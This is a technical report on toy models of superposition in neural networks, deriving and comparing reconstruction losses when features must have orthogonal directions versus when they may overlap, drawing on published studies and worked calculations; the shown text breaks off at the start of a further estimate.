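# What a neural network loses when superposition is forbidden: predictions from toy models

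## What does forbidding superposition mean, and how is its cost measured?

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations. The length of that list is the layer's width, m, and the list can be pictured as a point in a space of m dimensions. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks describe this point in terms of features, which are properties of the input, such as a curved edge in a photograph or the fact that a sentence is in French. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has dimensions. The features then share dimensions, which makes the network hard to analyze, so researchers want to know how much worse it would do if every stored feature had to have a direction of its own. In small artificial networks, where the experimenter chooses the features, they can calculate the answer exactly or approximately.

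### Features as directions

The calculation assumes that layers hold information in a way researchers call linear representation. Each feature i has a direction W_i in the layer's space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x_1 and x_2, the layer holds the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2. A later layer reads feature 1 by measuring how far this sum extends along W_1. Feature 2 doesn't affect this reading if W_1 and W_2 are orthogonal (at right angles). Otherwise, it adds an error called interference.

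A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Superposition uses these nearly orthogonal directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic and Harvard, gives the standard account of how this works.

Features in real networks are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron) and leaned towards the last, though they admitted it is slightly circular. A feature also may not always correspond to a single direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some quantities in language models vary along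 curves and that some concepts occupy several dimensions at once. Neither difficulty arises in the toy models, because each feature is one coordinate of the input vector and the network stores it along one direction or not at all.

The sparsity and importance of features affect how much a network loses when superposition is forbidden. A typical feature is absent from most inputs. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head. The firing probability p is the chance that a feature is non-zero in a given input, and Elhage and colleagues write the sparsity, 1 − p, as S. A feature's importance, I, is the weight given to errors on that feature in the network's loss. A floppy-ear detector helps a lot in telling dog breeds apart, while other features hardly help.

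### The toy model

The network of Elhage and colleagues has to squeeze a list of n features through a layer of width m, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the input, a list of n feature values. The matrix W has m rows and n columns, and its columns are the directions W_1, …, W_n. The hidden layer h is the point in m dimensions. The network reads each feature back along the same direction used to store it, so Wᵀ, the transpose of W, appears in the second line. The network then adds a constant b_i, the bias, to each output and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

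The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from [0,1], independently of the others. The loss is the squared error, weighted by importance, summed over features and averaged over inputs:

L = Σ_i I_i · E[(x_i − x′_i)²]

Later papers change these conventions. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) draws activations from [0,2], gives all features equal importance and averages the loss over the n features. Doubling every activation and bias doubles the output, which quadruples the squared error. Multiplying the paper's losses by n and dividing by 4 therefore converts them to the summed, [0,1] convention (own calculation).

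### Why a linear network has nothing to gain

Take away the ReLU and the network is linear. Its loss then has roughly the form

L ~ Σ_i I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_j·W_i)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression from earlier work on linear networks, and they call its two terms feature benefit and interference. The network gains by representing a feature because the first term shrinks to zero as the length of W_i approaches 1. The second term squares the dot product of two feature directions, so it grows when they overlap, whether the dot product is positive or negative.

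The gain can never outweigh the interference because the rank of WᵀW is limited. Perfect reconstruction would require WᵀW to be the n × n identity matrix, but it passes through m dimensions, so its rank is at most m. The closest rank-m matrix to the identity leaves a squared error of n − m. Shi and colleagues use this to show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance σ², no linear readout has an error below σ²(n − m). A network that stores m features orthogonally and drops the other n − m reaches this minimum, as do some overlapping arrangements.

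The result depends on the features being uncorrelated, as they are in the basic toy model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. The best linear network then stores the main axes of variation in the data (its principal components), and many features share those axes. If the data vary along no more than m axes, reconstruction is perfect even though the feature directions overlap, because what leaks into a feature from the others is information about that feature.

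### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU back in place, it helps to sort inputs by how many features are active at once. For n independent features with the same p, the loss becomes

L = (1 − p)^n · L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) · L_1 + … + p^n · L_n

where L_k collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. When p is small the first two terms dominate. L_0 is only a penalty on positive biases, so the interesting one is L_1:

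L_1 = Σ_i I_i ∫ (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖²x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ∫ ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

with the integrals running from 0 to 1. These are feature benefit and interference again, but the interference now sits inside a ReLU. If W_i and W_j point away from each other, their dot product is negative, the ReLU turns the leaked signal into zero, and the overlap costs nothing so long as only one feature is active. A small positive overlap can be harmless too, if a slightly negative bias pushes the leak below zero. That remedy has a cost of its own, since the bias also weakens genuine signals.

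For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions with their directions at 120° to one another, so that every pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t, then WᵀWx is (t, −t/2, −t/2), and the ReLU returns (t, 0, 0), which is exactly right. The output is wrong when features are active together. With two active at full strength, the network outputs 1/2 for each instead of 1 (own calculation). With all three equally active, their contributions cancel and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such collisions with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point of the plane.

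The harm from interference depends on how often features are active together. At p = 0.05, two or more of the three features are active in about 0.7% of inputs, whereas a network that drops the third feature misses it in 5% of inputs (own calculation). Guo and colleagues generalize this argument by considering a network that already stores m features orthogonally and adds one more, pointing directly away from one of the others. The gain is of order p and the added interference is of order p², so a network without superposition is never optimal when features are independent and rarely active.

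Trained networks behave this way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored only the five most important features, as did the ReLU network when every feature was always active. On sparser data, the ReLU network began to store extra features in overlapping directions, and the overlap affected the less important features first.

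### Orthogonal directions, single-feature neurons and penalties

People mean at least three things by "a network without superposition". This report mainly examines what a network loses when all the features it represents must have mutually orthogonal directions. The network can then represent at most m features, and the rest have W_i = 0.

A stricter requirement is that each neuron, meaning each coordinate of the hidden layer, respond to only one feature. Such neurons are called monosemantic. Orthogonal feature directions do not guarantee this. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored on two neurons, one each, whose directions are then rotated by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, but the directions are still orthogonal and rotating them back recovers everything. The survey also describes work in which random initialization, together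 with regularization or noise, left neurons polysemantic in layers wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Polysemantic neurons therefore do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause, a caution that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, also gives. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, but then uses "more monosemantic" as shorthand for less superposition, which can mislead readers.

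In the toy model above, the stricter demand adds no further loss. The hidden layer has no activation function, and the output depends on W only through WᵀW, which doesn't change when the hidden layer is rotated. We can therefore rotate any orthogonal arrangement until each stored feature has its own neuron, without changing the loss. This fails in a layer whose neurons each apply a ReLU, because a rotation changes which values the ReLU sets to zero.

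A penalty is weaker than either constraint. It adds a term to the training loss that discourages overlap, such as the L1 penalty on hidden activations that Elhage and colleagues suggest. Depending on the penalty's strength, the network may keep some overlap or give up features it could have stored without overlap. Training balances reconstruction against the penalty, so there is no reason to expect the reconstruction loss to equal the loss under strict orthogonality.

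The formal definitions are also somewhat loose. Elhage and colleagues write that a representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. Taken literally, this covers every network in the toy model, including one that stores m features perfectly and ignores the others, because W has n columns in fewer than n dimensions. The test makes sense only if we leave out the columns for features the network does not represent. Prieto and colleagues instead require that each feature in a set overlap with at least one other, and that some decoder recover all of them to a chosen accuracy. A set of m or fewer features can meet these conditions. The difference between the definitions does not affect the lowest loss, because a network that represents at most m features can store them orthogonally without error and gains nothing from letting them overlap.

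### The loss with superposition forbidden

The orthogonality constraint makes the lowest possible loss easy to derive. Suppose m of the features have orthogonal directions of length 1 and zero biases. Feature values are never negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and these features contribute no error. Every other feature has W_i = 0, so its output is the constant ReLU(b_i). The constant with the smallest mean squared error is the feature's mean, and the remaining error is its variance.

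A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on [0,1] has mean p/2 and mean square p/3. Its variance is therefore p/3 − p²/4. The network does best to keep the m features with the largest I_i · Var(x_i), which gives

L_orth = Σ_{dropped i} I_i(p_i/3 − p_i²/4)

Guo and colleagues derive the same result for a general distribution of activation strengths. Their term for each dropped feature is 4p/3 − p², which is four times the one above because they use different units. Their derivation uses only each feature's own firing probability, so in this model the formula holds even when features are correlated.

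If the network output zero for dropped features instead of their mean, each would add p/3 to the loss, which overstates the variance by about 4% at p = 0.05 but by 60% at p = 0.5 (own calculation). Comparing against that baseline would attribute to superposition a gain that a well-chosen bias already provides. The variance peaks at p = 2/3 and then declines, so dropping a feature that is always active adds less loss than dropping one that is active two thirds of the time, because the value of an always-active feature is easier to guess (own calculation).

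When all features have the same p and an importance of 1, the formula reduces to (n − m)(p/3 − p²/4). A network that stores nothing and always outputs each feature's mean has a loss of n(p/3 − p²/4). So without superposition the layer removes a fraction m/n of the error, however rare the features are. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, a size Elhage and colleagues used in their experiments, the fraction is 7.5% (own calculation).

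If the features are uncorrelated, L_orth is also the lowest loss the linear network can reach on the same data. The rank argument still applies when each feature is weighted by its importance and variance. The smallest error a matrix of rank m can leave is the sum of the n − m smallest values of I_i · Var(x_i), which equals L_orth (own calculation). For such data, forbidding superposition therefore raises the network's loss by exactly the amount the ReLU had reduced it.

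### Excess loss and loss ratio

Write L_sup for the lowest loss when directions may overlap freely. Two numbers then describe the cost of the constraint:

excess loss = L_orth − L_sup

loss ratio = L_orth / L_sup

A network that is allowed superposition can still use an orthogonal arrangement, so the excess loss is never negative and the ratio never falls below 1. Shi and colleagues define a similar quantity, the "superposition benefit" of a given W, as the error of the best orthogonal arrangement at the same width minus the error of W. Their decoder can be anything within a chosen class, whereas the toy model's decoder is tied to W.

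The two numbers can rank the same cases differently. Excess loss is in the units of the loss, so it changes if one rescales the importances or averages over features instead of summing. The ratio stays the same under these changes, but a ratio of 10 may describe a difference between two tiny errors. In an invented example, a fall in loss from 0.10 to 0.05 gives an excess loss of 0.05 and a ratio of 2, while a fall from 0.0010 to 0.0001 gives an excess loss of 0.0009 and a ratio of 10. Which difference matters more depends on what one cares about, so it seems safest to report both numbers.

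The losses with and without superposition must be measured on the same data. Networks trained at different levels of sparsity use different amounts of superposition, but their losses are not comparable because changing the sparsity also changes the task. Elhage and colleagues warn about this in a note to their experiments on computation. The formula for L_orth shows how large the distortion can be. With 400 features of importance 1 and 30 dimensions, L_orth falls almost fivefold, from 5.94 at p = 0.05 to 1.22 at p = 0.01 (own calculation), even though the network has no superposition at either setting and its weights W are identical in both. A fair comparison keeps the features, their firing probabilities and importances, and the width the same, and changes only whether directions may overlap.

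L_sup is harder to obtain than L_orth, which comes from a formula, because L_sup is a minimum over all possible arrangements and training may stop short of it. For one set of networks with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. A trained network's loss can only overestimate L_sup, so subtracting it from L_orth tends to understate the cost of forbidding superposition. In the very smallest networks, such as one that must fit two features into one dimension, the losses of the candidate arrangements can be calculated by hand.

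## What does it cost to forbid superposition for two features in one dimension?

With two features and one hidden dimension, W is a pair of numbers and the hidden layer holds a single number, h. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, and each is active independently with probability p. Elhage and colleagues compared three ways of storing them. W = [1, 0] keeps the first feature and ignores the second, W = [0, 1] does the reverse, and W = [1, −1] stores both in opposite directions, which they call an antipodal arrangement. They published the comparison as a diagram. The losses derived here are my own calculations, with activations in [0,1] and the loss summed over the two features.

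### The two losses

If superposition is forbidden and I is at most 1, the network does best to keep the first feature. By the formula for dropped features, its loss is then

L_orth = I(p/3 − p²/4)

In the antipodal arrangement, h = x_1 − x_2. A positive h stands for the first feature and a negative h for the second, so the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). Both outputs are exactly right when only one feature is active, but the features partly cancel when both are. For example, if x_1 = 0.9 and x_2 = 0.4, then h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.4. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values.

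The cost of a collision is therefore the mean of min(x_1, x_2)². Two independent values drawn uniformly from [0,1] both exceed t with probability (1 − t)², so the smaller one has density 2(1 − t), and

E[min(x_1, x_2)²] = ∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Both features suffer this error, with weights 1 and I, and both are active with probability p². The loss is

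L = (1 + I)p²/6

The antipodal arrangement has the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), the value at which the two losses are equal. This threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, when the features are equally important, and 0.16 when I = 0.1. If I is above 1, the network would drop the first feature instead, and the threshold becomes 4/(5 + 2I), which is also 0.16 at I = 10.

For equally important features, the losses are as follows.

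| Firing probability p | Loss with one feature dropped | Loss with W = [1, −1] | Excess loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 1.25 |
| 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 0.0748 | 0.0272 | 0.0476 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0275 | 9.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.00083 | 0.0152 | 19.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.00331 | 0.000033 | 0.00328 | 99.25 |

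*Own calculations for I = 1.*

Forbidding superposition adds p/3 − 7p²/12 to the loss. This excess peaks at 1/21 when p = 2/7, then shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. The ratio of the loss without superposition to the loss with it is 1/p − 3/4, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Going from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01 divides the excess loss by about eight and multiplies the ratio by almost eleven.

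As p falls, the ratio grows because dropping a feature adds loss of order p, while collisions add loss of order p². The excess loss shrinks because rare features contribute little to the loss under either arrangement. However, the excess loss per appearance of the dropped feature rises towards 1/3, which is the feature's entire mean square when active. The ban therefore matters most for moderately common features if we care about average performance, but most for rare features if we care whether the network can handle them at all.

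### Tuning the weights and biases

With zero bias, antipodal weights slightly longer than W = [1, −1] give a lower loss because they compensate for outputs that are too low when both features are active. Gerraty (2023) derived the exact loss for two equally important features in a network without biases in a short talk, *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*. In terms of p, the best antipodal weights have a squared length of (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p), which is 1.01 at p = 0.1. They lower the loss by p³/(24(4 − 3p)), or about 0.3% at p = 0.1 and 3% at p = 4/7 (own calculation).

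Gerraty's network has no bias, so it cannot output the mean of a dropped feature, and the arrangement that competes with superposition is also different. Both features point the same way, with weights of 1/√2, and the network outputs their average for each. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and guessing its mean (own calculation). Gerraty found that this arrangement ties with superposition at a sparsity of about 0.418, which is p ≈ 0.582. Reducing p²/3 by the gain from tuning and solving for the crossing gives the same value, so the talk is an independent check on the simpler threshold of 4/7.

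Biases make a bigger difference to how one should interpret the threshold of p = 4/7. Without the ReLU, W = [1/√2, −1/√2] with a bias of p/2 on both outputs is one of the overlapping linear arrangements that have exactly the same loss as dropping a feature. The ReLU replaces any negative output with zero, which is always closer to the true value because features are never negative. So for equally important features, this arrangement has a lower loss than dropping one at every p strictly between 0 and 1 (own calculation). The loss is about 4% lower at p = 4/7 and 0.3% lower at p = 0.8, and further tuning could only widen the gap. The threshold is thus the point above which one particular arrangement no longer does better than dropping a feature. Forbidding superposition still increases the loss above 4/7, though very little when the features are active most of the time.

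None of this tuning matters much when features are rare. To avoid a loss proportional to p, an arrangement must reproduce a lone active feature almost exactly, so its weights must be close to 1 and −1 and its biases close to zero. Small departures from these values change the loss only by terms of order p³ (own calculation). At p = 0.1, adjusting the lengths and biases of the antipodal arrangement together lowers its loss by less than 1%, so the lower rows of the table would hardly change.

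### The trained networks and the abrupt switch

Elhage and colleagues compared this theory with trained networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each point of this grid, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured each point by how strongly the networks represented the second feature and how much that feature's direction overlapped with the first feature's.

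The trained and theoretical diagrams have the same three regions. The network ignores the second feature when it is unimportant and fairly common, gives it the only dimension when it is important and fairly common, and stores both features when they are rare. An independently written 2024 code companion to Elhage and colleagues replicated every plot in the paper, so the result does not depend on one group's code. The colours show the weights, not the loss, so the trained diagram is good evidence about when superposition appears but doesn't measure how much the network would lose without it. Averaging also blurs points where different runs found different arrangements.

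In both diagrams the boundaries look sharp. Elhage and colleagues call the switch a first-order phase change, the physics term for transitions such as melting ice. This happens in the theoretical model because each candidate arrangement has a loss that varies smoothly with p, and the lowest achievable loss follows whichever curve is lower. Where two curves cross, the lowest loss is continuous but its slope jumps. With equal importances, the slope is 8/21 just below p = 4/7 and 1/21 just above it (own calculation). The best weights also jump, with the second weight going directly from 0 to −1.

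The same thing happens in Gerraty's network, where the weights are free to take any value. Both the shared direction and the antipodal arrangement are local minima at every sparsity, so any small change to the weights raises the loss. A network in one of them can therefore stay there after the other has become better. Adding biases might soften the switch for equally important features. The biased antipodal arrangement described above has a lower loss than dropping a feature on both sides of the threshold, so the point where the simple candidates' losses cross doesn't show whether the switch is abrupt.

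In larger networks, each feature can be either clearly represented or almost absent while the fraction represented changes smoothly with width. Guo and colleagues trained networks of varying width with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and one with directions of almost no length. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, and the fraction represented rose continuously to 1. The kink in the two-feature loss is therefore a poor guide to the shape of the loss curve in a large network.

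### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features and two dimensions, varying the importance of the third, "extra" feature relative to the other two. They described each candidate by the direction in feature space that W ignores, and considered four:

- W ⊥ [0, 0, 1] drops the extra feature and gives each of the others a dimension.
- W ⊥ [1, 0, 0] drops one of the ordinary features instead.
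- W ⊥ [0, 1, 1] makes the extra feature share a dimension with an ordinary one, as an antipodal pair.
- W ⊥ [1, 1, 0] pairs the two ordinary features and gives the extra feature a dimension of its own.

The two dimensions do not interfere, so the two-feature formulas give all four losses (own calculation). With importances of 1, 1 and I, the losses in the order listed are I(p/3 − p²/4), p/3 − p²/4, (1 + I)p²/6 and p²/3.

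When the extra feature is the least important, the network either drops it or pairs it, and the threshold is still 4I/(2 + 5I). When it is the most important, it always gets its own dimension, and the network either drops one of the two ordinary features or pairs them. It switches between these options at p = 4/7, however important the extra feature is. In the two-feature case, by contrast, a very important feature made sharing less favorable because it had to be part of the pair. With three equally important features, the penalty for forbidding superposition is exactly what the table above shows, because the choice in both cases is between one dropped feature and one colliding pair.

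Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, W ⊥ [1, 1, 1], which puts all three features in joint superposition as an equilateral triangle. The omission is not serious for rare features, even though elsewhere in the paper they call the triangle the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. With directions of length 1 at 120° to each other and zero bias, the triangle's loss is p²(3 + p)/8, against p²/3 for one antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension (own calculation). At p = 0.1, the triangle's loss is about 16% higher. Each collision in the triangle adds less loss, 1/8 instead of 1/3, but three pairs of features can collide instead of one. Tuning changes the losses only at order p³, so it cannot reverse this ranking when p is small, although it might when features are common.

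### Where training settles

These comparisons assume that the network finds the best arrangement, but even tiny networks often don't. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimize than networks with three. When they stored five features in two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the best result. Plotting the failed runs together showed the loss of each geometric arrangement, and the curves crossed where the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped.

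Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied this behaviour in more detail, with six features in two dimensions. Each input has exactly one active feature, which is the limit of extreme sparsity. They derived a formula for the loss and proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. A "5-gon" stores five features as the corners of a pentagon and drops the sixth. Its loss is 0.0687, or 0.0618 if the bias supplies the mean of the dropped feature. A hexagon storing all six has a loss of 0.0482. Its directions have length 1.32 and its biases are −0.618, because neighbouring features overlap positively.

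They then followed training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. The loss stayed level for long periods near these critical points and dropped suddenly between them. Networks moved from four stored features to five, and then learned the right bias for the sixth, but Chen and colleagues never saw one move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They allow that this step may happen with low probability. They deliberately started their first set of runs close to a square, so those runs don't show how often networks started at random would get stuck.

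A training run that gets stuck can make forbidding superposition look less harmful than it is. On the same data, the best orthogonal arrangement stores two features and has a loss of 0.194. This is 0.146 more than the hexagon's loss, or 4.0 times as large, and 0.133 more than the better pentagon's, or 3.1 times as large (own calculation). An experimenter who took the pentagon for the optimum would underestimate the difference in loss by about 9%, and the ratio by more.

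*Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theory of why training stops at such points. The stable end points of gradient descent are arrangements in which groups of features spread evenly over the dimensions they share and use all the available capacity. Such an arrangement need not have the lowest loss.

Similar traps exist outside the superposition model. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) examines two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network of the same kind. When both networks had the same number of neurons, training from 10,000 starting points often ended at one of a few loss levels above zero, even though a perfect solution existed. When the trained network had one extra neuron, nearly every run reached zero loss. The task is different, but the result suggests that a wider network may outperform a narrower one partly because it is easier to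 train.

*If you're training any type of toy model of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more radical objection. It argues that mean squared error gives a network no incentive to use superposition, so any other pressure in the experiment will probably produce a network without it. One of its authors had run into this problem, and the post recommends a different loss. As a general claim, this conflicts with the two-feature case, where the antipodal arrangement cuts mean squared error by a factor of nine at p = 0.1. The claim does hold for the linear network with uncorrelated features, so whether squared error rewards superposition depends on what the network can do to the interference after reading out each feature.

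## How does the cost depend on how rarely features are active?

With two features in one dimension, making the features rarer reduced the excess loss but made the loss ratio much larger. The same happens when many features share many dimensions, although a layer may then be too narrow to store all the features even in superposition. In the calculations below, every feature has an importance of 1 and the same firing probability p, and the features are independent unless stated otherwise.

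### Dropped features and opposite pairs

The loss can be expanded by the number of active features, where each feature is active with probability p. A dropped feature contributes to L_1, the loss on inputs with one active feature, so it adds p/3 − p²/4 to the total, which is roughly proportional to p when p is small. Two features stored in opposite directions add loss only when both are active, so together they add p²/3.

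If the layer has m dimensions for n features, and m is at least n/2, it can put n − m pairs of features in one dimension per pair and give each remaining feature its own dimension. The loss is then (n − m)p²/3. If the network drops n − m features instead, the loss is (n − m)(p/3 − p²/4), which is 1/p − 3/4 times as large. This ratio doesn't depend on n or m and is the same as for two features in one dimension (own calculation).

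Pairs help much less in a narrow layer. If n is larger than 2m, then n − 2m features are still not stored, and each adds about p/3 to the loss. The ratio therefore can't exceed (n − m)/(n − 2m), however rare the features are. For n = 400 and m = 30, that limit is 1.09 (own calculation). To do better, the network has to store more than 2m features. In m dimensions, some of their directions must then have positive overlaps, and the network needs negative biases to suppress them.

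The expansion also becomes less useful as n grows, because its first terms dominate only when np is small. With 400 features and p = 0.01, four features are active on average, and only 9% of inputs have fewer than two (own calculation). Features that overlap in pairs are unaffected because each has only one partner, but a feature that overlaps with hundreds of others receives interference on almost every input. Elhage and colleagues point out that features in their networks often avoid this by forming small groups that overlap only among themselves.

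### Dimensions per feature

To see how many features a network stores as they become rarer, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with n = 400 and m = 30 at a range of firing probabilities. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions, since a stored feature has a length near 1 and a dropped one a length near 0. Dividing m by this sum gives the dimensions per feature:

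D* = m / Σ_i ‖W_i‖²

As p falls, D* has plateaus at 1, where each stored feature has its own dimension, and at 1/2, where the features form opposite pairs. The plateau at 1/2 covers a wide range of firing probabilities. The number of features makes little difference as long as it is much larger than m, and doubling m doubles the number of features stored.

They also measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives:

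D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature in an opposite pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values cluster at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°).

D_i is the more reliable measure when biases are negative, because networks then learn longer directions to compensate. In the six-feature hexagon described earlier, the directions have length 1.32, so D* is only 0.19, while D_i is 1/3 (own calculation), which is each feature's actual share of the two dimensions.

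These plateaus describe the geometry of the features, and superposition can lower the loss very little even on a plateau. On the plateau at 1/2, the network stores 60 features instead of 30 but still drops the other 340, so by the bound above, forbidding superposition would raise its loss by less than 9%. Elhage and colleagues also thought there was a good chance that the neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

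### Interference as noise

In larger networks, the shapes matter less and statistics matter more. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained networks with up to 8,192 identical features whose activations lay in [0,1]. Their networks use separate matrices to store and read features, whereas Elhage and colleagues use one matrix and its transpose. As n grew, the networks came to treat all features alike. One network with 512 features and p = 0.045 multiplied every feature's own signal by about 1.29, and every bias was about −0.18, with variations of only about 0.01.

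The overlaps between different features looked random, and no small group of them dominated. The interference reaching a given output is then a sum of many small contributions, so it behaves like Gaussian noise. Only its variance affects the loss. If V = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature, Cowsik and colleagues show that the noise has an average variance of at least

σ² = V(n/m − 1)

They also constructed weights that reach this bound and form a pattern resembling a Persian rug. The constructed network's loss closely matched that of the trained networks.

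The bound also implies the earlier result that a linear network does no better than a network without superposition. If a linear network spreads interference evenly over all n features, the error is smallest when each reading is multiplied by m/n. The error is then V(1 − m/n) per feature, or (n − m)V in total, which equals the error from dropping n − m features (own calculation). Because identical, independent features vary equally in every direction, keeping any m directions reduces a linear network's loss by the same amount, which is proportional to m/n.

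The ReLU improves on this because most outputs should be zero when features are rare, and a moderately negative bias removes most of the noise on them. In the trained networks, the loss fell steeply as soon as m/n rose above zero, and more steeply for smaller p. Cowsik and colleagues derived the loss at high sparsity. If m/n is far below p, the loss per feature is about p/3, as if the network had stored nothing. If m/n is far above p but still small, the loss is of order p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. Since np is the number of active features E, this loss is p times a factor of order E/m. The improvement therefore depends on the number of active features per dimension, whereas the orthogonal network is limited by the total number of features per dimension.

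They also claim that no function applied to each output separately, and no rule that selects which outputs to keep, could improve on the ReLU by more than a constant factor. Even a decoder given the exact set of active features would have to estimate their strengths from noisy readings, which leaves an error of order p²n/m. However, their upper bound for the ReLU has a factor of log(1/p) that the lower bound lacks, so the proof doesn't rule out an advantage for better decoders that grows slowly as features become rarer.

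This analysis relies on a symmetry that Cowsik and colleagues observed in trained networks. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove results for all possible weights in a related model. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and let activations be positive or negative. They measure how far a network can reduce the loss from its value when every output is zero. Without superposition, the best reduction is of order pm, and a linear network does no better. With superposition and an activation function t^k, the best reduction is of order pm^k when p is below about m^(−k) and n exceeds m^k. For the cube, this is larger by a factor of order m². If the activation strengths follow a suitably well-behaved distribution, the reduction can never exceed order m, so superposition can multiply the benefit of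 the layer by at most roughly 1/p. These results support the general picture, but the exponents are specific to power activations and do not carry over to the ReLU.

### The critical width

Guo and colleagues worked out when a network stores all its features and what happens to the loss when it doesn't. The figures in the rest of this section follow their convention, in which activations range over [0,2] and the loss is an average over features. The loss on a dropped feature is then 4p/3 − p².

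Guo and colleagues approximate the split described earlier between represented and nearly absent features by giving r features directions of equal length and giving the other features no direction. They then calculate the loss in three steps.

1. The noise on a represented feature is Gaussian. Its variance is the number of active represented features, times 4/3 (the mean square of an active feature), times the smallest possible average squared overlap. That overlap is close to 1/m when r is much larger than m.
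2. The network chooses the length and bias that minimize the loss. For rare features in a wide enough layer, a represented feature then costs about (2/3)(p²r/m) log(1/p), where log is the natural logarithm.
3. The network chooses r. Representing another feature saves about 4p/3, but the new feature has an error of its own and adds noise to all the others. These two costs are equal, so r stops growing when a represented feature costs half as much as a dropped one.

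The third step gives r = m/(p log(1/p)), as long as this is below n. The network can represent everything once the width reaches

m* ≈ E log(n/E)

Guo and colleagues call this the critical width. Well below it, dropped features dominate and the loss is about 4p/3 per feature. It grows in proportion to E and depends only weakly on the width. Well above it, the loss is about

(2/3)(E²/(nm)) log(n/E)

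which grows roughly as the square of E. The trained networks followed both patterns, and the critical width scaled with E log(n/E) as predicted. Most settings used a single training run, but where Guo and colleagues repeated a setting ten times, the results barely varied.

The formula for r also agrees with the earlier finding that doubling m doubles the number of stored features, since r/m depends only on p. But it cannot reproduce the plateaus at 1 and 1/2, because it puts the dimensions per feature at p log(1/p), which never exceeds 0.37 (own calculation). The theory describes features that each overlap with many others, whereas at the plateaus each feature overlaps with at most one other.

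The constant in front of E log(n/E) is less certain than the scaling. The formula implies that the critical width rises when activation strengths vary more, but in trained networks it fell. Guo and colleagues reproduced this decrease only when they evaluated their approximation numerically.

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation (2026)* tested a related formula on 48 much smaller configurations of the toy model, with 10 to 40 features of unequal importance. The formula predicts the lowest loss a narrower network can reach. Its predictions correlated with the measured losses at 0.93, but their average error was 94% of the measured value. A version without the adjustment for sparsity had essentially no predictive power. Formulas of this kind seem better at ranking cases than at estimating the size of the loss, at least in such small networks.

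### A worked example

Take 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, and a layer of width 1,000. The firing probability is 0.005 and the critical width is about 265, so the network should represent every feature. If superposition is forbidden, it drops 9,000 of them, and the loss per feature is

0.9 × (4p/3 − p²) = 0.0060

If superposition is allowed, the formula for wide layers gives

(2/3) × (50²/(10,000 × 1,000)) × log(200) = 0.0009

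The ratio is about 7 (own calculation). In the summed convention with activations in [0,1], the two losses are about 14.9 and 2.2.

Changing only the number of active features gives the following estimates.

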